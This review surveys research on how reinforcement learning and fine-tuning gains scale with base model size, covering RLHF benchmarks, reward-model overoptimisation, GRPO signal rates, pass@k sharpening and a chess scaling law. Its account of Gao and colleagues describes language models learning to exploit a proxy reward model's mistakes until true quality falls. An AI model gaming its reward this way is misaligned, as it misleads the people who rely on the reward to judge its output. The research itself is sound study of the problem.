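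In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested how RLHF affected performance on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. When the prompt contained no solved examples, RLHF lowered the average score of their small models but raised it for models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. For models already fine-tuned on Python code, RLHF also lowered the small models' scores on the HumanEval coding benchmark and raised the large models' scores, although the feedback contained almost no code.

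However, the gains for the large models were modest. With solved examples in the prompt, the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models did about as well after RLHF as before it, so their CEG on that measure was close to 1. In programming, a well-chosen prompt improved the base code model slightly more than RLHF did. This suggests that RLHF mostly helped the large models understand what they had to do on the tests.

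Two features of the experiment also favoured the large models. Bai and colleagues collected the feedback mainly with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data resembled those models' own answers, and they acknowledged that this might have mattered. The multiple-choice format tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the opposite pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they called the "gold" reward. They used this model's labels on pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold reward, which rose at first and later fell as the language models learned to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

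For RL, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they started. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $R(d^*) = \beta d^*$. In their experiments, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy allowed a larger gain.

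They also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The larger model started with a higher gold reward but gained less before peaking. The two models peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points and exploited the proxy to almost the same degree. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

Gao and colleagues expected a larger model to have less to gain from a fixed reward model, but they tested only two sizes. A smaller gain in reward also does not necessarily mean a smaller compute-equivalent gain, because extra pretraining may also add less gold reward when the starting reward is higher.

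Both studies can be right, because Bai and colleagues measured scores on tests that the RL did not target, while Gao and colleagues measured answer quality, which it did target. Gao and colleagues also point out that Bai and colleagues scaled the reward model together with the language model. In such runs, a larger language model is also trained with a better reward model.

Later work confirmed that the reward signal limits the gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of human-style comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. The 500-fold increase raises that quantity by only about 40%.

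Developers have since changed the source of the reward. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback. Direct alignment algorithms train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula still fits these algorithms' results. For maths and code, a program can now check the answer. A larger model does not become too capable for such a program to judge, as it might for a small reward model, so the shrinking gains Gao and colleagues saw may not carry over to RL with verifiable rewards.

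### The first compute-equivalent estimates, 2023

Davidson and colleagues converted published results for these and other methods into CEGs. Their estimates varied widely between benchmarks, as the table shows.

| Method | Highest CEG | CEG on other benchmarks | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: SFT and RLHF | > 3,900, following instructions | > 130 on three; no gain on many | 0.31% |
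| Minerva: fine-tuning on scientific papers | > 67, harder maths and science | about 5 on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM | about 10% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | > 67, joining last letters | 1.2 to 2 on seven, with later models | none |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | > 43, predicting text | almost no gain on two | < 3.3% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | > 26, SuperGLUE (language understanding) | about 2 on two | none |
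| Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | > 26, maths | – | about 0.05% |
| Training on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | > 22, coding | – | about 0.04% |
| Toolformer: learning to use tools | > 20, facts, maths and dates | no gain in translation | about 0.1% |
| Orca: learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10, range of benchmarks | – | about 2.5% |

InstructGPT was OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. SFT raised human raters' preference for its answers more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RLHF then added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two figures to get 3,900, but considered the result too optimistic because RLHF optimises for human preference. The 130 is the ratio between the largest and smallest models tested (175 billion and 1.3 billion parameters), so comparing those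 models could not have given a higher lower bound, however large the true gain.

Minerva is PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text with the mathematical notation left intact. To estimate its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), they also fitted a straight line to the base models' scores against the logarithm of compute. This gave a CEG of 1,700 on the MATH benchmark but only 5 on GSM8K. When Minerva also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the estimate for MATH rose to 1.2 million. They called some of these figures "implausibly high".

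The CEGs are so extreme because the conversion from points to compute, $10^{\Delta S / b}$, is exponential. The CEG of 1,700 on MATH means that fine-tuning added 3.2 times as many points as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, and the CEG of 5 on GSM8K means that it added 0.7 times as many. Relative to pretraining, fine-tuning was between four and five times as effective on MATH as on GSM8K, but the CEGs differ by a factor of 340.

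The line also has to extend far beyond the data. PaLM's largest model used 67 times as much compute as its smallest, so even for the smallest model, a CEG of 1,700 corresponds to a base model with 25 times as much compute as the largest. The slope is also uncertain. On GSM8K, PaLM without chain-of-thought prompting gained about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and 8.8 points between 62 billion and 540 billion. Chain-of-thought prompting added 20.3 points to the 62-billion model, which gives a CEG of about 6,900 with the first slope and 200 with the second.

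These estimates cannot show a trend with scale because each comes from a different method, benchmark and model size. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, extended the analysis to study how the gains were changing over time. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that answering the question would require new experiments.

### A joint law for fine-tuning, 2024

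Zhang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind for supervised fine-tuning. Their multiplicative law fitted English–German translation better than the additive one when model size varied. For fine-tuning that updates the whole model, the fitted law on that task was

$$L = \frac{1.2 \times 10^5}{N^{0.52}\, D_f^{0.15}} + 0.75$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D_f$ the number of fine-tuning examples. Ten times more fine-tuning data divides the first term by $10^{0.15}$. Increasing $N$ by a factor of $10^{0.15/0.52}$, or about 1.9, has the same effect, whatever the starting size.

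A separate law of the same form, fitted with pretraining tokens in place of parameters, had an exponent of 0.21 for tokens, less than half the exponent for parameters. The gap was similar on the other two tasks.

| Task | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for pretraining tokens | Exponent for fine-tuning data | Tenfold fine-tuning data, in parameters | Tenfold fine-tuning data, in pretraining tokens |
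|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.9x | 5.2x |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 2.6x | 6.7x |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 2.3x | 6.2x |

Doubling either parameters or pretraining tokens doubles pretraining compute, but on English–German translation, doubling parameters cuts the reducible loss after fine-tuning by about 30%, while doubling tokens cuts it by about 14%. The same improvement from fine-tuning is therefore equivalent to using 1.9 times as much compute to pretrain a larger model, or 5.2 times as much to pretrain on more tokens.

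The evidence for a constant multiple is weaker outside English–German translation. On English–Chinese translation, the multiplicative law had a lower average error on held-out results than the additive law, both for model size (0.018 against 0.022) and for pretraining data (0.0049 against 0.0051). On summarisation, the additive law, under which the equivalent factor grows with scale, had the lower error for both model size (0.013 against 0.014) and pretraining data (0.005 against 0.007).

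The fits for model size used only four sizes, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, with a 16-billion-parameter model held back as a test. On English–Chinese translation, the law predicted that model's performance poorly, partly because its pretraining had been unstable. The fits for pretraining data used checkpoints from one training run of a 1-billion-parameter model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that separate full training runs would have been better.

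The law also can't be used to calculate the CEG of fine-tuning over no fine-tuning, because it predicts infinite loss when $D_f$ is zero. It can only be used to compare more fine-tuning with less. Researchers have since proposed other forms, including a "rectified" scaling law for choosing which model to fine-tune, listed in the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025).

### Gains that grew and gains that shrank

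Between 2021 and 2024, whether gains grew or shrank with model size depended on the method and the measure. They grew for instruction tuning on unfamiliar tasks, for chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K and for RLHF on general benchmarks. Gains from RLHF shrank when Gao and colleagues measured them in gold reward.

Whether gains grow or shrink with model size can depend on how they are measured, even for a single method. *FLEx* (2026) tested a way of prompting models with written explanations. Larger models seemed to gain little in accuracy, because many of them already scored between 80% and 95%. But the method often removed the largest share of remaining errors in the larger models.

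The measures also disagree about PaLM's results on the sports test. Chain-of-thought prompting added 20 points to the 8-billion-parameter model's score, 22 to the 62-billion model's and 15 to the 540-billion model's, so the largest model gained the fewest points. But it removed 45%, 77% and 76% of their errors, so the smallest model gained least by that measure. Interpolating between the larger models' scores without chain-of-thought prompting gives a CEG of about 17 for the 8-billion model. The 62-billion model with chain-of-thought prompting outscored every PaLM model without it, so its CEG is known only to be above 9. The CEG on the sports test could therefore have risen or fallen between these two sizes, whereas on GSM8K it rose from below 1 to above 9.

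## Theory: why the return to reinforcement learning depends on the base model

RL with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, so what it can achieve depends on what the base model already does. There are arguments that the benefit grows with base scale and others that it shrinks. Under most of them, the benefit measured in points first rises and then falls, but the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) doesn't have to follow the same pattern.

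### How often a group of attempts is useful

In GRPO, a group of attempts provides a training signal only if some succeed and others fail. A stronger base model solves hard problems more often, so more of its groups should contain both outcomes, and it should learn more from the same number of attempts.

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. A group of 16 fails completely with probability $(1-p)^{16}$ and succeeds completely with probability $p^{16}$, so the share of mixed groups is

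$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

| Success rate per attempt | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups | 1.6% | 15% | 81% | over 99.9% | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |

With groups of 16 attempts, a model with a success rate of 0.1% makes about 1,000 attempts for each mixed group (one with both successes and failures), while a model at 10% makes about 20. Mixed groups become rarer again as the success rate rises above 50%. Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts a weak model makes for each mixed group. At a success rate of 0.1%, 6.2% of groups of 64 are mixed, compared with 1.6% of groups of 16, but each group takes four times as many attempts.

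Harder problems move the peak towards stronger models. Suppose a solution takes several steps and the model must get every step right. The shares of mixed groups for short and long problems are then:

| Accuracy per step | 70% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups, 5-step problem | 95% | over 99.9% | 55% | 7.7% |
| Mixed groups, 50-step problem | almost none | 7.9% | over 99.9% | 55% |

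Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% nearly halves the share of mixed groups on the 5-step problem but multiplies it by more than 12 on the 50-step problem. The same improvement in the base model can therefore make RL more or less productive, depending on the problems. A developer who keeps replacing easy problems with harder ones can keep the share of mixed groups near its peak at every base scale.

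A shortage of mixed groups might only delay learning, in which case a weak base model needs a longer RL run but can still reach a high score. Once training on a few successes has raised the success rate, more groups become mixed. GRPO also gives rare successes extra weight. A lone success among 16 attempts has an advantage of about +3.9, compared with +1 for each success in an evenly split group.

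Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested how high a model's initial success rate must be for RL to start improving it. Three small language models had to apply two to four operations in sequence to a five-digit string. Each operation either rotated the digits or added three to the first digit. Qu used supervised fine-tuning to produce checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with different success rates, then gave each the same RL run of 150 updates.

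| Pass@1 before RL | Points gained from RL |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% (three checkpoints) | 17 to 39 |
| 5% to 6% (two checkpoints) | 27 to 39 |
| 19% | 68 |
| 55% | 43 |
| 75% | 24 |
| 96% | 3 |

Nine other checkpoints solved none of the test problems before RL, and eight of them gained nothing. The ninth, a version of Google's Gemma, had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and RL raised its pass@1 to 48%. RL can therefore produce large gains even when the initial success rate is very low, but it needs at least some successful attempts.

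The gains rise and fall roughly as the calculation suggests. However, the checkpoints differed in model family and fine-tuning, not in base scale, so the experiment can't show how much pretraining compute it takes to reach the peak.

### Coverage: what pretraining leaves for RL to find

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, extend the idea of a success rate to whole distributions of responses. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under a reference distribution, such as the pretraining data, and let $\hat\pi$ be the pretrained model. The coverage profile is

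$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of reference responses that the model produces at least $N$ times less often than the reference distribution does, so a lower value means better coverage. Suppose a correct solution has a probability of 10% under the reference distribution. A model that writes it 1% of the time covers it at $N = 16$, because 10% is only 10 times 1%. A model that writes it 0.1% of the time is off by a factor of 100, so it covers the solution at $N = 128$ but not at $N = 16$.

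Best-of-N draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that its shortfall in reward is proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, up to constant factors, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

They also prove that pretraining improves coverage. Pretraining favours the model that gives the training text the highest probability, and making a response $N$ times too rare lowers its log-probability by about $\log N$. A model that makes many of the responses in its training data far too rare therefore can't be the best fit. So with more pretraining data, Best-of-N has more good responses to find, provided that the data contain good responses often enough.

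For flexible classes of model, their bound has the form

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\left(\frac{K}{n}\right)^{\frac{1}{s+1}} + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $K$ and $s$ describe how flexible the class is, and $c$ depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. With enough data, the term containing $\log N$ dominates. Squaring the number of attempts, say from 16 to 256, halves that term. If $s = 1$, quadrupling the data also halves it, whatever the starting amount.

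If RL behaved like Best-of-N and this bound were close to the truth, extra attempts would be worth a constant multiple of pretraining data. That would only weakly support the multiplicative reading, because the bound is a worst case and, like Zhang and colleagues' law for fine-tuning, can be used to compare more attempts with fewer but not RL with no RL.

Results for Best-of-N may also not apply to RL. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, whereas RL updates it after each batch, so the model may later find solutions that it couldn't find at first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal conditions for RL to succeed are unclear.

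A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee better coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the loss kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. Two base models with the same loss may therefore respond differently to RL.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found that the content of the pretraining data affects how much models gain from RL. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text, then used RL on GSM8K problems. The mixtures included one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM, a set of 12.3 million synthetic problems with solutions written as code. The models with the most TinyGSM gained the most from RL and reached the highest scores.

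But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of a different dataset, OpenMathInstruct1, the model's final accuracy was lower. The models usually settled on the solution format of a single dataset during RL, and this one settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format, even though the model's TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate before RL. So pretraining can increase the return to RL by making good solutions more common, but extra tokens don't always do that.

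### Headroom on a fixed test

A test score can't exceed 100%, and a stronger base model starts closer to that limit. RL therefore has fewer points left to add.

*Composition-RL* (2026) illustrates this with models of four sizes. It compares ordinary RL with RL on problems made by chaining two existing problems, and tests the models on chains of three. The table shows how much higher the models scored after training on chained problems than after ordinary RL.

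| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary RL | RL on chained problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% | 29 points |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% | 27 points |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% | 20 points |

The 14-billion-parameter model scored highest with ordinary RL and gained the least. The 30-billion-parameter model started with a lower score and gained about twice as many points. The gain was more closely related to the starting score than to model size.

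A smaller gain in points from RL doesn't necessarily mean a smaller compute-equivalent gain (CEG), because more pretraining also adds fewer points when the score is near its maximum. Suppose the base model's score $S$ follows an S-shaped curve in which the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{S}{1-S}$, rise by 1 for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If RL has a CEG of 10 at every scale, it takes a base model from 5% to 12.5% (a gain of 7.5 points), from 50% to 73% (23 points), or from 95% to 98% (3 points).

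Qu's results could likewise be consistent with a constant, rising or falling compute-equivalent gain (CEG). RL added 43 points to a starting score of 55% and 24 points to a starting score of 75%, but it removed about 95% of the errors in both cases. Neither the point gain nor the share of errors removed can be converted to a CEG without a curve showing how the score rises with pretraining compute.

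RL also becomes less productive when the model already solves nearly all of the training problems. If 99% of its attempts are correct, 85% of its groups of 16 attempts contain no failures and so provide no signal. A harder test would not change that, so developers would have to find harder training problems with answers that a program can check.

### Whether RL sharpens old skills or builds new ones

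A broader argument for a shrinking gain is that RL only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. A larger base model is already more reliable at those things, so RL can improve it less.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for the premise. It compares base models with their RL-trained versions on maths, code and visual reasoning, allowing many attempts at each problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts.

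In a separate experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model tended to assign high probability to the RL model's solutions, and that it could solve nearly all the problems the RL model could. They checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to very hard problems. Of 25 such GSM8K problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning.

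If RL can only sharpen the base model's output distribution, the RL model's pass@1 can't exceed the base model's pass@k for some large $k$. The CEG is then at most the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase for a base model's pass@1 to match the original base model's pass@k. Researchers can estimate this factor without doing any RL by measuring pass@1 and pass@k on base models of different sizes.

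The gap between the base model and this ceiling can widen as the base model improves. Suppose perfect sharpening turned a problem's pass@256 into its pass@1. At a base success rate of 0.01%, pass@256 is 2.5%, so RL could add at most 2.5 percentage points. At 2%, pass@256 is over 99%, and RL could add 97 points. At 90%, it could add 10. The room for sharpening on any one problem therefore grows until the success rate reaches about 2% and then shrinks. A larger base model has less to gain on problems that smaller models already solve often, but may have more to gain on problems they almost never solve.

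Current methods also leave much of this room unused. Yue and colleagues tested six RL algorithms, and with each one the RL model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Better algorithms could therefore raise the CEG even if RL only sharpens the base model's output distribution.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the premise in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 string functions with meaningless names, so that it could not have learned them in pretraining. They then trained it with RL on problems that applied two functions in succession, rewarding only the correct final string, and tested it on combinations of functions it hadn't seen during RL.

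After RL on two-function problems, accuracy on combinations of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems never raised accuracy on three-function problems above 2.6%. The model also didn't learn to combine functions from RL on single functions.

Extra attempts narrowed the RL model's lead on problems with one or two functions, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. On combinations of five, they widened it from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that studies such as Yue and colleagues' used problems on which the base model already had a high pass@k, and that RL therefore provided little incentive to learn anything new.

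If RL builds new skills by combining old ones, its benefit could grow quickly with base model scale. A model with twice as many basic skills has four times as many ordered pairs to combine and eight times as many triples. But the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would rise only if RL exploited these combinations faster than extra pretraining did. If no base model of any size could learn a combination without RL, the CEG for that task would have no meaningful value.

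In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used programming puzzles based on an old Flash game and written in a new programming language. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO with groups of 16 made no progress, as the mixed-group calculation predicts.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for each test case that its program passed. The model learned enough from this partial credit to solve a puzzle occasionally, but it soon stopped improving. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and for about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

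The result makes base scale look less decisive, because a better reward made up for the lack of initial successes. A developer who uses only pass-or-fail rewards might find that RL greatly improves a larger model but not a small one, and conclude that the CEG rises steeply with scale. With partial credit, the small model might gain just as much. However, a model that fails 128 times could still have a small chance of success, so Sun and colleagues' experiment can't rule out that RL amplified extremely rare successes.

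Other experiments disagree about how much the base model must already know:

- Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pretrained a model on chains of symbol-rewriting rules. After RL, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.
- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 37% on unfamiliar combinations when RL followed training on the basic skills, compared with 10% after fine-tuning directly on combined problems.
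- In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended two-part problems to longer chains only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills.
- *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate maths skills, weak transfer to problems that combined them, and almost no success on problems that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that never required the model to combine skills.

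Qu's experiment helps reconcile these results. After fine-tuning on the two separate operations, all three models performed both almost perfectly, but two of the models never learned to combine the operations through RL. When 100 examples of combined operations were added to the fine-tuning, those two models occasionally solved whole problems. This gave RL complete solutions to reward, and it then raised their pass@1 by 27 and 39 points.

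On this account, the return to RL depends on how often the base model can already solve the problems. If it can't reach any solutions, RL with pass-or-fail rewards does nothing. If solutions are rare, RL can raise both pass@1 and pass@k, and if the model often solves the problems, RL mainly raises pass@1. A fixed set of problems moves through these stages as the base model improves. Finding out how the CEG changes along the way requires experiments on real base models, such as Shen and colleagues' pass@16 measurements in chess and the work in which researchers fitted RL ceilings to language models.

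### A mathematical model of all the training stages

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a system simple enough to analyse mathematically. In its version of pretraining, a linear network is trained on examples of $D$ numbers each and learns which directions in the data carry signal and which carry noise. Fine-tuning keeps these features fixed and trains a single layer of weights on top of them to make $T$ yes-or-no decisions in a row. SFT provides a label for every decision, although some labels are wrong, while RL provides a reward only if all $T$ decisions are right.

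With limited pretraining data, the learned features miss part of the signal, and no amount of fine-tuning can recover it. Let $\alpha$ be the number of pretraining examples divided by $D$. When $\alpha$ is large, the lowest achievable error per decision is approximately

$$e_B(\alpha) = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\pi(1-\Delta)}\,\alpha^{-1/2}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of dimensions that carry signal and $\Delta$ is the variance of the noise relative to the signal. Quadrupling the pretraining data halves this error. Patel and colleagues found that the final error after a long RL run stays above this limit but falls with the same exponent, as does the final error after SFT.

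When two errors fall with the same exponent, their ratio stays constant. If the final RL error is $r$ times the lowest achievable error at every $\alpha$, closing the gap is always worth $r^2$ times as much pretraining data. In the analysis, one version of SFT with perfect labels has a final error exactly $\sqrt{2}$ times the lowest achievable error, so replacing it with ideal fine-tuning would be worth twice as much pretraining data at every scale. Likewise, if the errors of SFT and RL fall with the same exponent, switching from SFT to RL is worth a constant multiple of the pretraining data.

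This is a multiplicative relationship between post-training methods, not the compute-equivalent gain from RL over a plain base model. Pretraining in this system produces features but no decisions, so without fine-tuning the system can only guess, however much data it was pretrained on.

The result also depends on the baseline. In the version of the system where the weights can grow freely, the error of SFT levels off at about 14% if 5% of labels are wrong, even with unlimited pretraining data. RL avoids this floor because its rewards are assumed to be correct. The multiple from RL relative to noisy SFT would therefore grow without limit.

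Shorter RL runs behave differently from fully converged ones because rewards are rare at first. If the system must make $T$ decisions and gets each right with probability $P$, it earns a reward with probability $P^T$. Guessing at random, with $P = 1/2$, it earns a reward once in 64 episodes for $T = 6$ and once in 4,096 for $T = 12$. Performance therefore plateaus at the start of RL, and SFT shortens this plateau. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, on GSM8K. When the analysis is extended to several skills, the time RL needs falls exponentially as the system's initial proficiency in those skills rises. The multiple from a fixed, short RL run could thus grow even where the multiple from a fully converged run stays constant.

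The analysis is severely simplified. Real fine-tuning changes the whole network, and the steps of a real solution depend on one another. The analysis also varies the amount of pretraining data rather than model size, so it is more relevant to longer pretraining than to larger networks.

Patel and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide compute between pretraining, SFT and RL. Pretraining got the largest share, while RL's share first rose and then fell as the total budget grew. Under the simple multiplicative law, RL's share would stay constant. It varies here because a limited budget doesn't allow every stage to run to convergence and SFT can partly substitute for RL, even though final RL error falls with the same exponent as the theoretical limit.

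## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

The most direct way to find out how the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) changes with base scale is to pretrain base models of different sizes or for different lengths of time, then train each one with RL. This would be extremely expensive at the frontier, so the experiments use models with at most 4 billion parameters. The experiment that comes closest to answering the question uses models that play chess.

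### A scaling law for chess

Chess suits this purpose because human games are plentiful and a program can check every move. Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in games from the website Lichess, using between $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, the training text listed several ways the game might continue, as written-out reasoning, followed by the best one.

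For RL, they used GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. They ran RL on models of four sizes (20 million, 50 million, 200 million and 680 million parameters), each pretrained for several lengths, 36 combinations in all. They counted ten FLOPs of RL compute per parameter for each token in an attempt: two to generate it, two to run a reference copy of the model and six for the update.

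Over the range they tested, the share of puzzles solved in one attempt rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute. Their law for this share, $R$, is

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{pt}}$ is pretraining loss. They set $C_{\text{ref}}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, so $f$ is the score after that much RL and $g$ is the RL slope. The two functions are

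$$f(L_{\text{pt}}) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85\,L_{\text{pt}}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(N,T) = a + b\log_{10} T + c\log_{10} N$$

The straight line approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve, so the law doesn't imply that RL can keep raising the score forever. Shen and colleagues fitted the line to puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because the stronger models had nearly mastered the easiest ones and had small RL slopes on them.

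Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in absolute value after $10^{16}$ FLOPs of RL and 0.99 after $10^{20}$. The RL slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. Model size had a weaker effect. The paper gives $b$ and $c$ only for fits that leave out one of the four model sizes. In these fits, ten times more tokens adds 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the slope, while ten times more parameters adds 0.4 to 1.4 points. The two effects are nearly equal when the fit leaves out the 680-million-parameter model, so the weaker effect of size depends partly on which models are included.

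To test the law, Shen and colleagues predicted each run from a fit to the other 35. The root-mean-square error was 1.0 points when they used the measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they had to predict the loss from $N$ and $T$. When they left out one whole model size at a time, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest, so the law is least reliable when extrapolated to bigger models. Two checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter model that they had not used in the fit scored 1.9 and 3.2 points above the prediction after $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL, and also improved faster than predicted.

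The results were different when each model had 16 attempts at a puzzle. RL raised the pass@16 of the 20-million-parameter model, but pass@16 barely changed for larger models and sometimes fell slightly. By this measure, the CEG is above 1 for the smallest model and close to 1 for the others, so it shrinks with scale.

An analysis of individual moves helps explain why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely under the fine-tuned model. On hard puzzles, it promoted some correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened the wrong moves that were already most likely.

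The law also bears on how to split compute between pretraining and RL. In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best split rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. The rise from about 20% to 28% mentioned earlier is extrapolated across model sizes, from 50 million to 680 million parameters. These percentages are imprecise because somewhat different splits give nearly the same score, but the upward trend held when Shen and colleagues allowed for this. Still, a rising share doesn't establish whether the CEG grows or shrinks.

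### Converting the chess law into a compute-equivalent gain

Shen and colleagues did not calculate a CEG. The calculation below combines their published fits and does not appear in their paper.

It needs a curve for the score without RL. They fitted one to the fine-tuned models before RL, on the same puzzles:

$$R_0(L_{\text{pt}}) = 14.62 \times 10^{-4.30\,L_{\text{pt}}}$$

Setting $R_0(L')$ equal to the score after RL gives $L'$, the pretraining loss at which a model would do equally well without RL. The last step is to convert the change in loss into compute. Their pretraining law has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues', with an irreducible loss $E$ of 0.412, an exponent of 0.401 for parameters and one of 0.679 for tokens. When developers balance parameters and tokens optimally, these exponents imply that the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.252}$, so

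$$\text{CEG} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{pt}} - 0.412}{L' - 0.412}\right)^{1/0.252}$$

A base model with a pretraining loss of 0.55 needs about 8.7 times as much pretraining compute as one with a loss of 0.65. After $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL, the 0.65 model solves 6.2% of the puzzles. To match that without RL, a model would need a loss of 0.552. This reduces the reducible loss from 0.238 to 0.140, a factor of 1.70, so the CEG is 8.3. The 0.55 model solves 14.2% after RL. Matching that without RL would take a loss of 0.468, which reduces the reducible loss by a factor of 2.46, so the CEG is 36.

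The multiple therefore rises between these two models, but not everywhere. The table uses illustrative losses and adds a shorter RL run of $10^{18}$ FLOPs, for which the paper gives a separate fit of $f$.

| Pretraining loss | Relative pretraining compute | Score before RL | Score after $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL | CEG after $10^{20}$ | CEG after $10^{18}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.9% | 4.0% | 11 | 4.1 |
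| 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.4% | 4.8% | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.65 | 4.0 | 2.3% | 6.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 11 | 2.2 |
| 0.55 | 35 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 36 | 3.4 |
| 0.50 | 210 | 10.4% | 24.2% | about 2 million | 23 |

For both lengths of RL, the CEG falls at first and then rises. The initial fall may come from the choice of formula, because the fit for the score after RL includes a constant 3.1 points and the fit for the score before RL does not. At a loss of 0.75, this constant makes up most of the score after RL.

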